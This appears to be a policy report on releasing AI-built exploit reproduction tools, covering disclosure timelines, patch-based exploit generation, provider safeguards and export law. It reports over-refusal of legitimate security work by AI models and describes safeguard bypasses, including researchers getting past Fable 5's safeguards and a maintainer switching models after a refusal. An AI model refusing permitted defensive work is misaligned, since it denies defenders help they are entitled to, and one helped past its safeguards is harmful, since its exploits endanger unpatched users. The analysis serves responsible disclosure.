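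It helps to name the specific groups an exploit affects. For a Lanternbox exploit, these include the company, the photo shops, the hospital, its patients and anyone who might attack them. In the audit, only 31% of papers counted attackers among the affected groups.

To answer the third question, the developer must state which risks the precautions do not cover. For a gated PoC, a good answer might be that a recipient could leak it and that some systems will never get the fix. The developer can then explain why the expected benefit outweighs these risks, or choose a more restrictive option.

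To answer the fourth question, the team should run the tool with the newest open-weight model as well as the one in the paper. It should decide before the test what result would change its mind. For example, it might publish the program unless the new model turns more than one in ten of the crashes into working exploits. The exact threshold is a matter of judgement, but setting it in advance makes a bad result harder to explain away.

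For the fifth, telling people to install updates is correct but rarely enough, because many of the people at risk cannot install them. More useful help includes detection rules, a way to check whether a system is exposed, or a defence that works before the fix is installed. Roh and colleagues tested a defence of the last kind, in which an AI model reads a web application's source code and plans decoys for it. When a visitor falls for a decoy, a fixed program sends all their later requests to an isolated copy of the application. On the 20 new tasks, ARTEX compromised 15 of the real applications without the defence and none with it. Planning the decoys cost about $2 per application.

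The result is promising, though the tests favoured the defence by treating everything the attacker sent as coming from one visitor. The system would treat a real attacker who changed address as a new visitor. Requests that arrive before the system has identified the attacker also still reach the real application. Even so, only 7% of the audited papers offered this kind of specific help.

If the tool finds a new flaw, the team should also report it privately to the maintainer. The team should tell the model's provider if the tests got around the model's safeguards. Happe and Cito found nine papers in which researchers had deliberately got around safeguards, and none that mentioned reporting it.

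### Applying the checklist to CVE-GENIE

CVE-GENIE is a useful test of the checklist because its developers released almost everything and explained why. Their paper also appeared at CCS, whose ethics rules apply only in some cases.

Each run takes place in a new virtual machine, on a disposable copy of a standard system, so changes do not carry over to the next run. The machine communicates with its host only through a shared folder and a remote login. A reviewer might still ask what the host does with files that an agent leaves in that folder.

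The ethics statement in the conference version mentions defenders who need test sets and acknowledges the risk of misuse. It does not discuss the maintainers of the 267 projects with reproduced flaws, or the organizations that still run the old versions. A maintainer may welcome an exploit that can test future releases, while an organization that is late with its updates gains little from having it published.

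The third answer is the weakest. Ullah and colleagues argue that their exploits do not help attacks on unpatched systems, because every flaw they studied had a public patch. But a patch protects a system only after somebody installs it. The newest flaws in the collection date from May 2025, and the first version of the paper appeared later that year, so some patches may have been only months old when the exploits came out.

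The safety argument depends on every flaw having had a patch, but the researchers' stated selection criteria do not mention patches. They included every entry whose source code was publicly available. All the flaws may well have been patched, but the paper should make this easy to confirm, for example by listing the date of each fix.

The conference version's ethics statement does not address stronger models. This may be the most important question for CVE-GENIE, because its published success rate comes from models that are now several generations old. Testing newer models with and without the tool would show whether its uplift has grown or shrunk.

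The release partly answers the fifth question. Maintainers and security vendors get runnable environments, PoCs and verifiers, and users with access to a fix can install it. Users who cannot install a fix benefit less. Detection rules for the flaws that expose data would have been a useful addition, and the team could have derived them from its own runs.

Withholding the 428 exploits would not have solved these problems, because the published program can recreate most of the exploits for a few dollars each. The important decision was whether to publish the program. Ullah and colleagues at least made that decision openly, stating that they judged that the benefits outweighed the risk of misuse. Only four of the 54 papers in Happe and Cito's audit weighed the harms and included such a statement.

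To answer the third question properly, the researchers could have stated in a few sentences that these exploits work on any unpatched copy of the software, that the researchers do not know how many such copies exist, and that the program will also work on currently undisclosed flaws once their CVE entries appear. Readers could then judge whether better test sets are worth that risk.

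## Timing a release around patches and disclosure

Researchers have often published the details of a flaw a few weeks after its fix. They assumed that most users would have updated by then and that few attackers would have worked out the flaw. In November 2026, Google's Project Zero dropped this wait because AI agents can now work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately. Anthropic revised its own policy three days later but kept a 30-day wait. Anyone who releases a reproduction tool or its PoCs also has to judge how fast attackers are.

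### From private report to technical details

Coordinated disclosure begins with a private report to the maintainer. A finder who gets no answer can ask a coordination center to step in. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes how the center checks the report, decides whether to take the case and then contacts the maintainer. It turns away some valid reports because the flaw is minor or its staff are too busy.

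An embargo follows, during which everyone who knows about the flaw keeps quiet. Telling more people lets more of them prepare but makes a leak more likely. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC gives early notice to trusted people who can help with the solution and to critical infrastructure sites it believes are at risk. Project Zero (2019) declines requests for early notice by default. Its researchers had seen wider sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include.

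Meanwhile, the company prepares the fix. Silvanovich (2026), in *How to fix a bug in a fix*, divides this work into stages. Staff confirm the report, write the patch and test it. Sometimes a partner, such as a phone carrier, has to approve it. Users' devices then have to install the update, and some need a restart before it takes effect. AI can speed up the writing and testing, but it doesn't shorten the wait for a hospital's scheduled maintenance window.

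The advisory comes out with the fix or soon after, and lists what administrators should install. The technical details describe how the flaw works and often include a proof-of-concept exploit. Some finders publish these details with the advisory, and others wait. A reproduction tool can produce them from the advisory and the fix, so waiting protects users less than it used to.

Most finders also set a deadline, after which they publish whether or not a fix exists. Before Project Zero set deadlines, its researchers had let companies choose the publication date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed.

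### The current deadlines

In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced Project Zero's new rules on 13 November. The team now publishes details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it to the company, and will shorten this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. It no longer waits longer after a fix or gives a grace period for late fixes. The exceptions are flaws that attackers already use, flaws that others have made public, and cases where the company asks for earlier publication.

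Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) covers flaws that the company's models find in other people's software. For reports made on or after 1 January 2027, the disclosure deadline falls from 90 days to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and to 45 days for the rest. Once a patch is available, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days instead of 45 before it publishes full technical details. Google's general policy is 90 days, or sooner if the fix comes out first.

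The table shows how these rules apply to the Lanternbox flaw, which the company learned about on 2 March and fixed in the 14 April release.

| Policy | Rule | When the details would come out |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, before 13 November 2026 | 90 days to fix the flaw, then a 30-day wait | 14 May |
| Project Zero, now | 90 days after the report | 31 May |
| Project Zero, from 2 February 2027 | 60 days after the report | 1 May |
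| Project Zero, from 3 January 2028 | 30 days after the report | 1 April, 13 days before the fixed version |
| CERT/CC | 45 days after the report | 16 April |
| Anthropic from 2027, high severity, with a 14-day extension | 44 days to fix the flaw, then a 30-day wait | 14 May |

For now, Project Zero's new policy gives Lanternbox users more time between the patch and the release of details than the old one did, because the company patched fairly quickly. Users get less time than before when a company patches slowly. In an example from the old policy, *90+30 policy*, a company patches on day 83 and the details come out on day 113. Under the new policy, they would come out on day 90, a week after the patch.

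The 30-day rule is much stricter. Project Zero lists 57 of its 2026 reports as resolved by 3 November, and only 19 of them took 30 days or less. The median was 42 days. The maintainers of FreeType, a font library, needed at most four days, while Samsung needed between 36 and 94. These developers were working to a 90-day deadline and may be able to go faster. But the list leaves out reports still waiting for a fix. If developers had worked no faster, a 30-day deadline would have made two-thirds of the 57 flaws public before a fix existed.

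Companies told Project Zero that shortening the deadline immediately would expose their users to unfixed flaws. They also expected that a strict deadline would make companies handle the team's reports before more serious ones, and feared that those that could not meet it might stop trying. Silvanovich gives these concerns as the reason for shortening the deadline in steps. CERT/CC has long defended its 45-day deadline on similar grounds, arguing that large organizations already struggle to meet it and that a shorter one "won't realistically help the problem".

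Finders sometimes miss their own disclosure deadlines too, which gives maintainers little reason to hurry. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers and knew of patches for 629. Some reports were only days old, and 3,225 had gone out without an independent check, so those may include false alarms. But some serious flaws had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without being published, and the company has given their maintainers another 30 days. The security company VulnCheck had pointed out missed deadlines months earlier.

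VulnCheck also found that the earlier policy contradicted itself about what happens after a patch, and the revised text does not fully fix this. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to releasing details at the deadline or when a patch appears, whichever comes first, but elsewhere commits it to withholding "full technical details" for 30 days after the patch. These commitments are consistent if the first refers to a short notice and the second to a complete explanation. A developer could avoid the confusion by setting separate dates for the advisory, the explanation and the PoC.

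For each finding in its public ledger, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the details that doesn't reveal them. When the details come out, anyone can check that they match the hash. A research team withholding a PoC could use the same method to prove later that it had a working one on a certain date.

### Why a fix gives the flaw away

A fix shows an attacker where to look for the flaw. *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam, Song and Zheng, 2008) describes a way to use the fix to generate an exploit automatically. Many fixes add a check that rejects dangerous input. The method compares the old and new versions of a program, finds the added check, and calculates an input that would fail it. The old version lacks that check, so the input is likely to trigger the flaw there.

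"Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible" (2008) describes producing exploits for five Microsoft programs by comparing each program with its patched version, without any AI model. An input that only crashed the machine could count as an exploit. The paper warns mainly about staggered updates, because an attacker who gets a patch early can attack computers that won't receive it until days later.

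Brumley and colleagues discussed three remedies. A company could disguise the change a patch makes so that it takes longer to find, or deliver the patch faster. It could also send out the patch encrypted and release the key once most computers had a copy, so that everyone could install it at once.

Encryption would have changed the most, but administrators could not test the patch before the key came out, and computers that were offline at the time would still be patched late. It also doesn't suit open-source projects that develop their fixes in public. Neither encryption nor disguise has become normal practice for the products in Anthropic's patch study. According to Xiao and colleagues, Microsoft posts the patched program files in a public catalogue on the day of release, and Mozilla's fixes appear in its public source code before users get them. Companies are now trying to deliver patches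 faster.

Project Zero treats a public source-code patch as "usually equivalent to a public disclosure", even if nobody has labelled it as a security fix. It used this view to justify publishing details soon after a patch. Attackers have the resources to study each patch closely, while most administrators don't, so withholding details mainly leaves administrators uninformed.

### The OCaml case

In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the compiler for the OCaml programming language, described how little information an attacker may need. The OCaml project asks people to report serious flaws privately and can place them under embargo. In the case he described, the maintainers had shared a patch for discussion and would normally have released it within a week or two.

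About ten minutes later, Madhavapeddy's website began receiving requests of the type involved in the flaw, which try to reach files outside the permitted folder. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough…* (Willison, 2026) quotes Madhavapeddy, who concludes that automated watchers are following public repositories. Attackers send requests like these all over the web, so the timing is only suggestive. The patch was also already visible, so this half of the story is a case of somebody reading a fix very quickly.

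Madhavapeddy found that agents could locate the flaw from a rumour, "just by knowing roughly what it was about", and could therefore have exploited it well before the public patch. Madhavapeddy used DeepSeek V4 Pro because Claude Fable refused the task. The finding comes from one flaw and one experienced maintainer, who knew that there was something to find and could recognise it. An outsider would waste effort on false rumours, but that waste may be small if agents do the searching.

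Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, concludes that flaws can now become exploits too fast for current open-source embargo practices, and that projects need new processes. The cryptographer Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, repeats both warnings and agrees that a "mere rumor" is enough. Neither proposes a replacement. A reader's comment under Schneier's post lists Madhavapeddy's own suggestions: develop fixes in private, release continuously, and have the networks that deliver websites filter out attacks until users have the patch. Developing fixes in private is awkward for projects that rely on public review, though only security fixes would need it.

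The case also weakens an argument that Project Zero made in 2025. Since July of that year, the team has announced each report within about a week to warn companies that build on a component that a fix is coming. Each announcement names the vendor, the product and the deadline but gives no technical details, so Willis called it "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". A typical entry lists "Apple" and "Image Codecs", which is probably vaguer than the information Madhavapeddy's agents had. Naming the product would narrow the search much more if it were a library with a few thousand lines of code.

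A research team that wants to announce a result before the fix is out should therefore avoid naming both the product and the type of flaw. Zha and Wang did this when they wrote about Frameworks A, B and C.

### Faster releases and slower paperwork

Mozilla has moved Firefox's point releases, the small updates between major versions, from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. A fix that becomes public at a random moment now waits an average of between three and four days for the next point release, down from about 15. Xiao and colleagues reported the change in June, before GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox. The fastest of those took 12 hours, so even a week between releases leaves enough time for such an attack.

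Microsoft fixes most flaws on a monthly schedule. For the most critical flaws, and those already under attack, it releases fixes outside the schedule or as "hotpatches" that need no restart. Many large companies have similar emergency systems, which Silvanovich describes as suitable for small numbers of flaws. These systems would be less useful if AI made most flaws urgent.

The number of reports is also a problem for small projects. Willison reports that the maintainer of rclone, a program for copying files to cloud storage, had received about 20 security reports through GitHub in ten years and then more than 40 in one month. About three-quarters contained something that needed attention. GitHub used to assign a CVE number in two or three days but was now taking three to four weeks, so the project had to ship fixes marked "CVE-PENDING".

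That delay matters when a release's waiting period starts from the CVE entry. An administrator who relies on the catalogue may learn about a flaw weeks after the fix, while an attacker watching the source code learns about it the same day. The catalogue has also fallen behind in describing flaws. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reported in May that the US National Vulnerability Database had marked 29,000 backlogged entries as "Not Scheduled".

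Some changes in 2026 increased coordination. On 25 June, around 20 founding members, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, launched Akrites, a shared response team with one disclosure process for critical open-source projects. From 11 September, manufacturers must be ready to report actively exploited flaws within 24 hours under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, according to a July issue of *Policy Pulse* that also covers the Akrites launch. Both changes could help defenders react sooner, but they also mean that more people know about a flaw before it has a fix.

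### Choosing a date

A developer with a PoC for a recent flaw has four main options.

| When to release | What this assumes about attackers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| With the advisory | They can build the exploit immediately anyway | Less capable attackers get it while most users are exposed |
| After a fixed delay | Many need longer than the delay, or wait for someone else's exploit | Slow systems are still exposed when the delay ends |
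| After a set share of systems has the patch | Few will have an exploit before then, and few will bother with the remaining systems | Often nobody can measure the share |
| To defenders first | They can't get it from the recipients or work it out from hints | Leaks, and small organizations miss out |

Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about the second option. Silvanovich considers "zero patch-to-exploitation time" a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attackers, and thinks that waiting can put users at risk by "creating a false sense of secrecy". Anthropic wants to give users time to install the patch before detailed exploitation information comes out. The PaperCut case supports Silvanovich's view, since the attacker worked from the fix. But the agent in Unit 42's case searched GitHub for a popular exploit, and a delay would have kept such an exploit out of its reach, which supports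 Anthropic's position.

The right timing also depends on what the developer is publishing. Project Zero has argued that its PoCs rarely help attackers because each one usually covers only part of a full attack, and anyone able to complete it could have built something similar alone. This argument was more convincing when completing an attack took rare skill. It also doesn't apply to complete exploits, which Project Zero concedes attackers may reuse. Delaying the release of a PoC that already exposes data or gives control of a system is still worthwhile, even though the best attackers won't need the PoC.

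A fixed delay is hard to get right because users update at different speeds. Waiting 30 days after the release of Lanternbox 4.2 would have protected the photo shop, which updated on the first day, but the hospital would have faced a public exploit for 118 days. Nobody can know which of these is the typical user without looking at how people update.

A release can wait until a set share of systems has been patched, if someone can measure that share. A browser maker can often count how many copies of each version are in use, but a component maker usually can't, because other companies build the component into their products. Project Zero lists the date when the first user's device was protected as "unknown" for 46 of its 57 resolved reports.

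The percentage of installations patched can mislead because it doesn't show how many remain vulnerable. If 95% are patched, a program with 2,000 installations still has 100 vulnerable ones, while a program with two million has 100,000. The unpatched systems are also likely to include those whose owners had the most difficulty patching. A better rule would limit the number of exposed systems and also check who runs them.

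Giving the PoC to defenders first works best when the group is small and can act on what it receives, such as the maintainer and a few companies that write detection rules. It is harder to justify for widely used software, where almost everyone is a defender and any group large enough to be useful would be too large to keep the PoC secret. Early access also raises a fairness problem, which Anthropic faced with Project Glasswing after giving about 50 large organizations early access to Mythos Preview. Quartz (2026) reports that the company changed its rules in May, amid complaints that restricting access to the findings could disadvantage smaller organizations.

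None of these dates suits the reproduction tool itself, because it also works on newly fixed flaws. But a developer who runs the tool as a service can impose a rolling delay, accepting only flaws whose fixes have been available for at least, say, 90 days. Researchers could still build test sets from older flaws, and maintainers who prove that they control a project could be exempt. If the developer published the source code, anyone could remove the delay.

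### Devices that rarely get patches

Some devices will never be patched because their makers have stopped issuing updates. If a developer plans to delay a release until 90% of devices have the patch, that threshold might never be reached, so the developer should decide in advance what to do in that case.

Disclosure policies allow extra time for slow repairs but seldom address flaws that can't be fixed. Anthropic will agree on a schedule with the maker when a flaw affects critical infrastructure or requires changing a technical standard, and CERT/CC also extends its deadline for changes to standards. Project Zero waited 216 days to publish Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, but it had extended only ten of 2,103 deadlines by July 2025. A longer embargo helps if a fix is coming, but otherwise it only keeps owners from learning that they should protect themselves in other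 ways.

Here it makes sense to publish the warning early and hold back the proof-of-concept exploit for years, or permanently. The owner of an unpatched device needs to know which function is dangerous and how to block access to it. Silvanovich urges companies to prepare emergency measures other than patches, such as temporarily disabling the vulnerable part of a program. The hospital could have stopped its Lanternbox server from accepting pictures from outside until September, and it would not have needed an exploit to do so.

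Xiao and colleagues think the more durable answer is to reduce the number of flaws, for example by rewriting critical components in programming languages that prevent memory errors. This would help the next generation of devices, but those already in hospitals will mostly keep their current software.

### Blockchain contracts and their copies

Many blockchain contracts, the programs that hold users' money, can't be changed after their developers publish them. The developers of these contracts can't follow the usual sequence of fixing a flaw before disclosing it. They may be able to pause the contract if they built in a way to do so. Otherwise, users have to withdraw their money, or a rescuer has to take it before a thief does.

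Disclosure also often happens in the wrong order. A theft puts the attack on the public record, which helps imitators just as a published patch does with other software. TxRay took about an hour to turn such a record into a PoC, so withholding the PoC for a month gives little protection against someone with a similar tool, although it still hinders a copycat without one.

Copies of a flawed contract make disclosure harder. Other projects may have reused the code, as Beets reused Balancer's, and each has its own operators and depositors. Some operators are anonymous or have moved on, so there may be nobody to receive a private report. A public warning reaches depositors and thieves at the same time, and a thief may need only one transaction to take what hundreds of depositors would have to withdraw separately.

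The case for giving the PoC to defenders first is strongest here, provided they can move or freeze the money. The developer can search the blockchain for contracts with the same code, contact the operators who still exist, and work with experienced rescuers on the rest. This search will miss copies whose developers altered the code, but it should still come before publication, because a PoC that works on one contract may need only small changes to work on its copies.

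Because blockchain balances are usually public, a developer can add up the money left in the known vulnerable contracts and publish the PoC when the total falls below a set limit. That limit should be a dollar amount rather than a percentage. If the contracts held $3 million and depositors withdrew 95% of it, $150,000 would still be left to steal, while TxRay's explanation and PoC together cost less than $5.

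## Allowing for controls held by model providers, code hosts and governments

Developers of exploit reproduction tools decide what to publish and when, but they don't fully control what the tools can do. Most of these tools rely on a model that another company runs, and that company can refuse the work, check who is asking or close an account. The site that hosts the code can take it down, and a government can restrict access to the model or the code. These controls can make a release safer, but only against people who can't avoid them.

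### What the model providers block

TxRay and CVE-GENIE ran on OpenAI's models, so anyone who downloads a tool like these usually needs their own account with a provider.

In July 2026, Anthropic published a detailed list of what the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5 should block. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check requests and answers and stop those that look dangerous. They should always block requests for malware or help hiding an attack. They should also block exploit development and penetration testing, at least until Anthropic can better confirm who is asking. They often allow searches for flaws that other models could find. They should allow debugging, log analysis, fixes for known flaws and questions about historical vulnerabilities.

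Exploit reproduction mostly falls under exploit development. Anthropic says it blocks automatic exploit generation because people can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or a patch, which is close to what CVE-GENIE does. TxRay is harder to place because these classifiers don't cover cryptocurrency crime. Other safeguards cover some of the excluded topics, but the list doesn't specify which.

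The classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless, because Anthropic would rather stop some legitimate work than miss an attack. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In an automated run, the notice may go unread, so a research team could unknowingly measure a mixture of two models.

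OpenAI also combines several protections. It trains the model to refuse, checks its use with classifiers, and looks for abuse afterward. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that the safeguards on its Astra model may interrupt legitimate work, including long agent tasks unrelated to security. Users of OpenAI's own apps may get a chance to review the flagged action, but the task stops if it runs through the API, which most reproduction tools use.

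### Who can get the blocks relaxed

Both companies relax their safeguards for people and organizations they have verified. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and on the help pages for OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak.

| Access level | Main uses | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Individuals and organizations |
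| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing and exploit development | Organizations, for up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, for up to 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Sorting vulnerability reports, malware analysis, checking patches | Individuals and organizations |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research | Organizations |

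An independent researcher can get help with checking a reported flaw, but can't apply for the access levels meant for building exploits. A reproduction tool both checks flaws and builds exploits, so it may be blocked partway through.

Individuals who apply to Anthropic need a paid plan and a government identity document. OpenAI also asks individual applicants for a physical security key, requires them to be at least 18, and doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. If OpenAI turns someone down, its support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it.

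Anthropic asks for much more at the Red Team level, including background checks and controls on outgoing network traffic. A security firm can qualify with one item of evidence, such as a recent credit for finding a CVE. An in-house team has to prove that its employer runs a serious security program and that its members have relevant certificates or published work. Anthropic's guidance covers in-house teams, large and small testing firms, and government teams. Universities may apply, but a research group that builds reproduction tools fits none of those descriptions well.

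Daybreak Blue, the lower access level, may add very little for exploit work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports on OpenAI's tests of requests for advanced security work, such as developing exploit chains. The standard model responded to 1.5% of them, the version for Daybreak Blue users to 2%, and the specialized GPT-5.6-Cyber to 95%. Blue access probably helps more with everyday defensive tasks, which this test didn't cover. It now also reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

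Neither company lets verified users simply pass their access on, which affects developers who want to keep a tool private and run it as a service. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service, and the developer's staff must operate the model and review what customers receive. It also accepts applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that customers can prompt. Under an October version of its rules, Anthropic wasn't reviewing any product applications, so a developer should recheck the terms shortly before launch. OpenAI bars Daybreak users from serving customers and refers them to a separate partner program.

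### Wrongful refusals and unequal access

Defenders and attackers use much the same vocabulary, so a safeguard can easily confuse the two. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Models systematically refused legitimate requests containing security-related terms. The study dates from March and probably tested older models, so it is more useful for explaining the problem than for estimating current refusal rates.

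*I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes a block on an apparently harmless question about new settings in Git, a program that tracks changes to code. One anecdote can't show how common such blocks are, but Anthropic tells approved users to expect some mistaken blocks.

A dispute in June 2026 shows that a single PoC can lead to government restrictions on a model. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Amazon researchers then found a way past its safeguards, and the model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote a PoC for one. On 12 June, the US government restricted foreigners' access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

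Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organized a protest letter that nearly 150 security leaders had signed by the time of Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that they argued the restriction hurt defenders more than attackers and that other models could do the same work. When Anthropic later tested that argument, every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the comparison is the right one because it measures marginal uplift. If the result is correct, Fable 5 provided no marginal uplift on that demonstration.

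The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and users got Fable 5 back the next day. By then Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and had seen Amazon's findings, had predicted that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

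A tool built on Fable 5 would have stopped working for 19 days because of something its developer had no part in. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that other countries now have to plan for such interruptions, partly by keeping open-weight models in reserve. A developer who expects defenders to use a tool in emergencies has the same reason to support a second model. Supporting a second model also makes the tool more useful to attackers, who would no longer need a provider's permission.

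Access is also unequal in normal times. Anthropic may turn an organization down because of the legal environment in its country, the risk that a government could force it to hand over access, or a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or police agencies. These concerns are reasonable, but they can exclude a hospital's security contractor because of where the contractor is based. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns that a fully closed model leaves defence "dependent on a vendor's private allocation decisions". It argues instead for verified access, which OpenAI had planned to extend to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams.

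### How long a refusal protects anyone

Attackers can avoid a provider's rules by running a model themselves. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI regards the second comparison as weaker because it rests on fewer tests.

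Suppose a team publishes a reproduction tool in January that works only with the best closed models. If the lag stays the same, the tool could work with a downloadable model sometime between May and August. The team won't be able to recall it then, so it should decide whether to publish based on the model it expects in August. But the lag may change. AISI warns that its results don't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

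For an attacker without verified access, the practical lag may be shorter than AISI's figure. The best closed model is of little use to them if it refuses nearly all requests to build exploits. The safeguards on recent open-weight models barely hindered AISI's tests, and GLM-5.2 cost less than half as much per task as the closed model it matched. A weaker model that doesn't refuse may already be the better choice, as it seems to have been for the PaperCut attacker, who used a DeepSeek model. Such a model can also be better for defenders, as Hugging Face found when it investigated its break-in.

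In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would withhold the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Selected security partners could use it in controlled environments while the company tested and strengthened its safeguards. Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people used or modified the model once the weights were released. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable cyber models.

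Two weeks is long enough to install an existing patch, at least where updating works well, but rarely long enough to repair a newly found flaw. Project Zero's median repair time was 42 days, so most of the problems that Z.ai's partners reported would probably still have been unfixed when the weights came out. A lead of four to seven months would be long enough for most of those repairs, though not necessarily for places like the Lanternbox hospital to install them.

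Neither delay helps with flaws that maintainers fix after the model is released. Anyone with the weights can then start working from each new patch as soon as it appears, as Epoch AI did with GLM 5.3 and Firefox.

### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

On 10 March 2021, the Vietnamese researcher Nguyen Jang posted a PoC on GitHub for flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server. Microsoft had released patches eight days earlier, but attackers were already breaking into servers around the world. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed the code within hours. It cited its rules and said attackers were actively exploiting a recently disclosed flaw.

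Many security researchers protested. Dave Kennedy, founder of the security firm TrustedSec, objected that Microsoft had removed a researcher's code for a flaw in Microsoft's own product, even though the flaw had already been patched. Others defended the removal because tens of thousands of servers still lacked the patch. Both sides had a point, since Microsoft had a conflict of interest and the code put unpatched servers at risk. GitHub would have been in a stronger position if its rules had already clearly covered the case.

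GitHub put new rules out for comment in April 2021. Critics feared that the draft would let it remove any proof-of-concept exploit that attackers later misused, so GitHub revised it and adopted the new policy in June. The policy explicitly permits dual-use security research, including exploits. It forbids using GitHub to support an unlawful attack directly, for example by delivering malware from the site. In rare cases of widespread abuse, GitHub can restrict dual-use material. It would normally require visitors to log in, with removal as a last resort, and the owner can appeal. GitHub also encourages owners to label risky projects and provide a contact for security concerns.

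Under this policy, a developer can expect GitHub to host a reproduction tool and its PoCs unless they become part of an ongoing attack. The policy is a poor safeguard because GitHub would act only after serious abuse, and by then other people would have copies, as with ARTEX.

### Export controls

The law on exploit tools depends on where a developer works, what the tool does and how the developer shares it. The table outlines the main rules. Details differ between countries, and a developer with a borderline case needs a lawyer.

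| Rule | What it covers | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement, from 2013 | Exports of tools that generate, control or deliver "intrusion software", and of the know-how to develop it | Anything in the public domain and, since 2017, know-how shared for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
| EU Regulation 2021/821 | The same items when they leave the EU, plus some unlisted surveillance tools | The same public-domain and disclosure exemptions |
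| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Making or distributing programs designed mainly for computer crime, with criminal intent | Authorized testing and protection of computer systems |
| China's vulnerability rules, from 2021 | Publishing flaws before a fix, releasing tools made for harmful exploitation, sending undisclosed flaws abroad | Reports to the product's maker, including a foreign one |

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries on exports of weapons and dual-use goods. Each country implements it through its own laws. In 2013 its members added controls related to intrusion software, meaning software that evades monitoring or defeats protections to take data or run an outsider's commands. The controls cover software specially designed to generate an exploit, but not the exploit itself. An exploit-reproduction tool could fit that description, but a tool that only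 produces crashes probably would not.

Researchers objected that the controls would hinder routine work, such as reporting a flaw to a company abroad or joining an international bug bounty. Happe and colleagues report that the United States declined to adopt the original text after this backlash. The members narrowed the controls in 2017. American rules followed in 2022, with a broad exception for legitimate cybersecurity work.

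Under the public-domain exemption, a developer who posts a tool publicly on GitHub usually needs no export licence, but one who sends the same tool privately to a few trusted partners abroad may need one. Gated access may therefore be safer but involve more legal work. A team that plans to share a tool this way should ask its university's or company's export office before choosing the partners.

The EU regulation, in force since September 2021, applies the Wassenaar list directly in all member states. It also lets authorities require a licence for unlisted surveillance tools that a buyer may use for repression or serious human rights abuses. A tool that tests known flaws on a private copy of a program is unlikely to count as one of these. The EU updated its control list in November 2025, mainly to add items such as quantum computers and chip-making equipment.

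The most important recent change came from the American restrictions on Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the US Commerce Department treated remote access to a model as an export, although it had long advised companies that using software in the cloud was not one. The law firm thinks the same reasoning could apply to other online services that find or exploit software flaws. These might include a reproduction tool that foreigners use through a website.

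The restrictions are a weak precedent because they lasted less than three weeks, applied to a single company and faced a court challenge from a customer. But the department reserved the right to reimpose them. Woodward and Rogoyski compare such controls to the American limits on exporting encryption in the 1990s, which largely failed because people could copy and publish the software. They expect open-weight models to cause the same problem.

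### Criminal law and China's rules

The Budapest Convention is the main international treaty on cybercrime. Under Article 6, its members make it a crime to produce, sell or distribute a program designed or adapted primarily for offences such as illegal access, if the person intends someone to use it that way. Countries may opt out of much of the article. The article expressly excludes tools for authorized testing or for protecting a system, so it should not cover a developer who publishes a reproduction tool in good faith.

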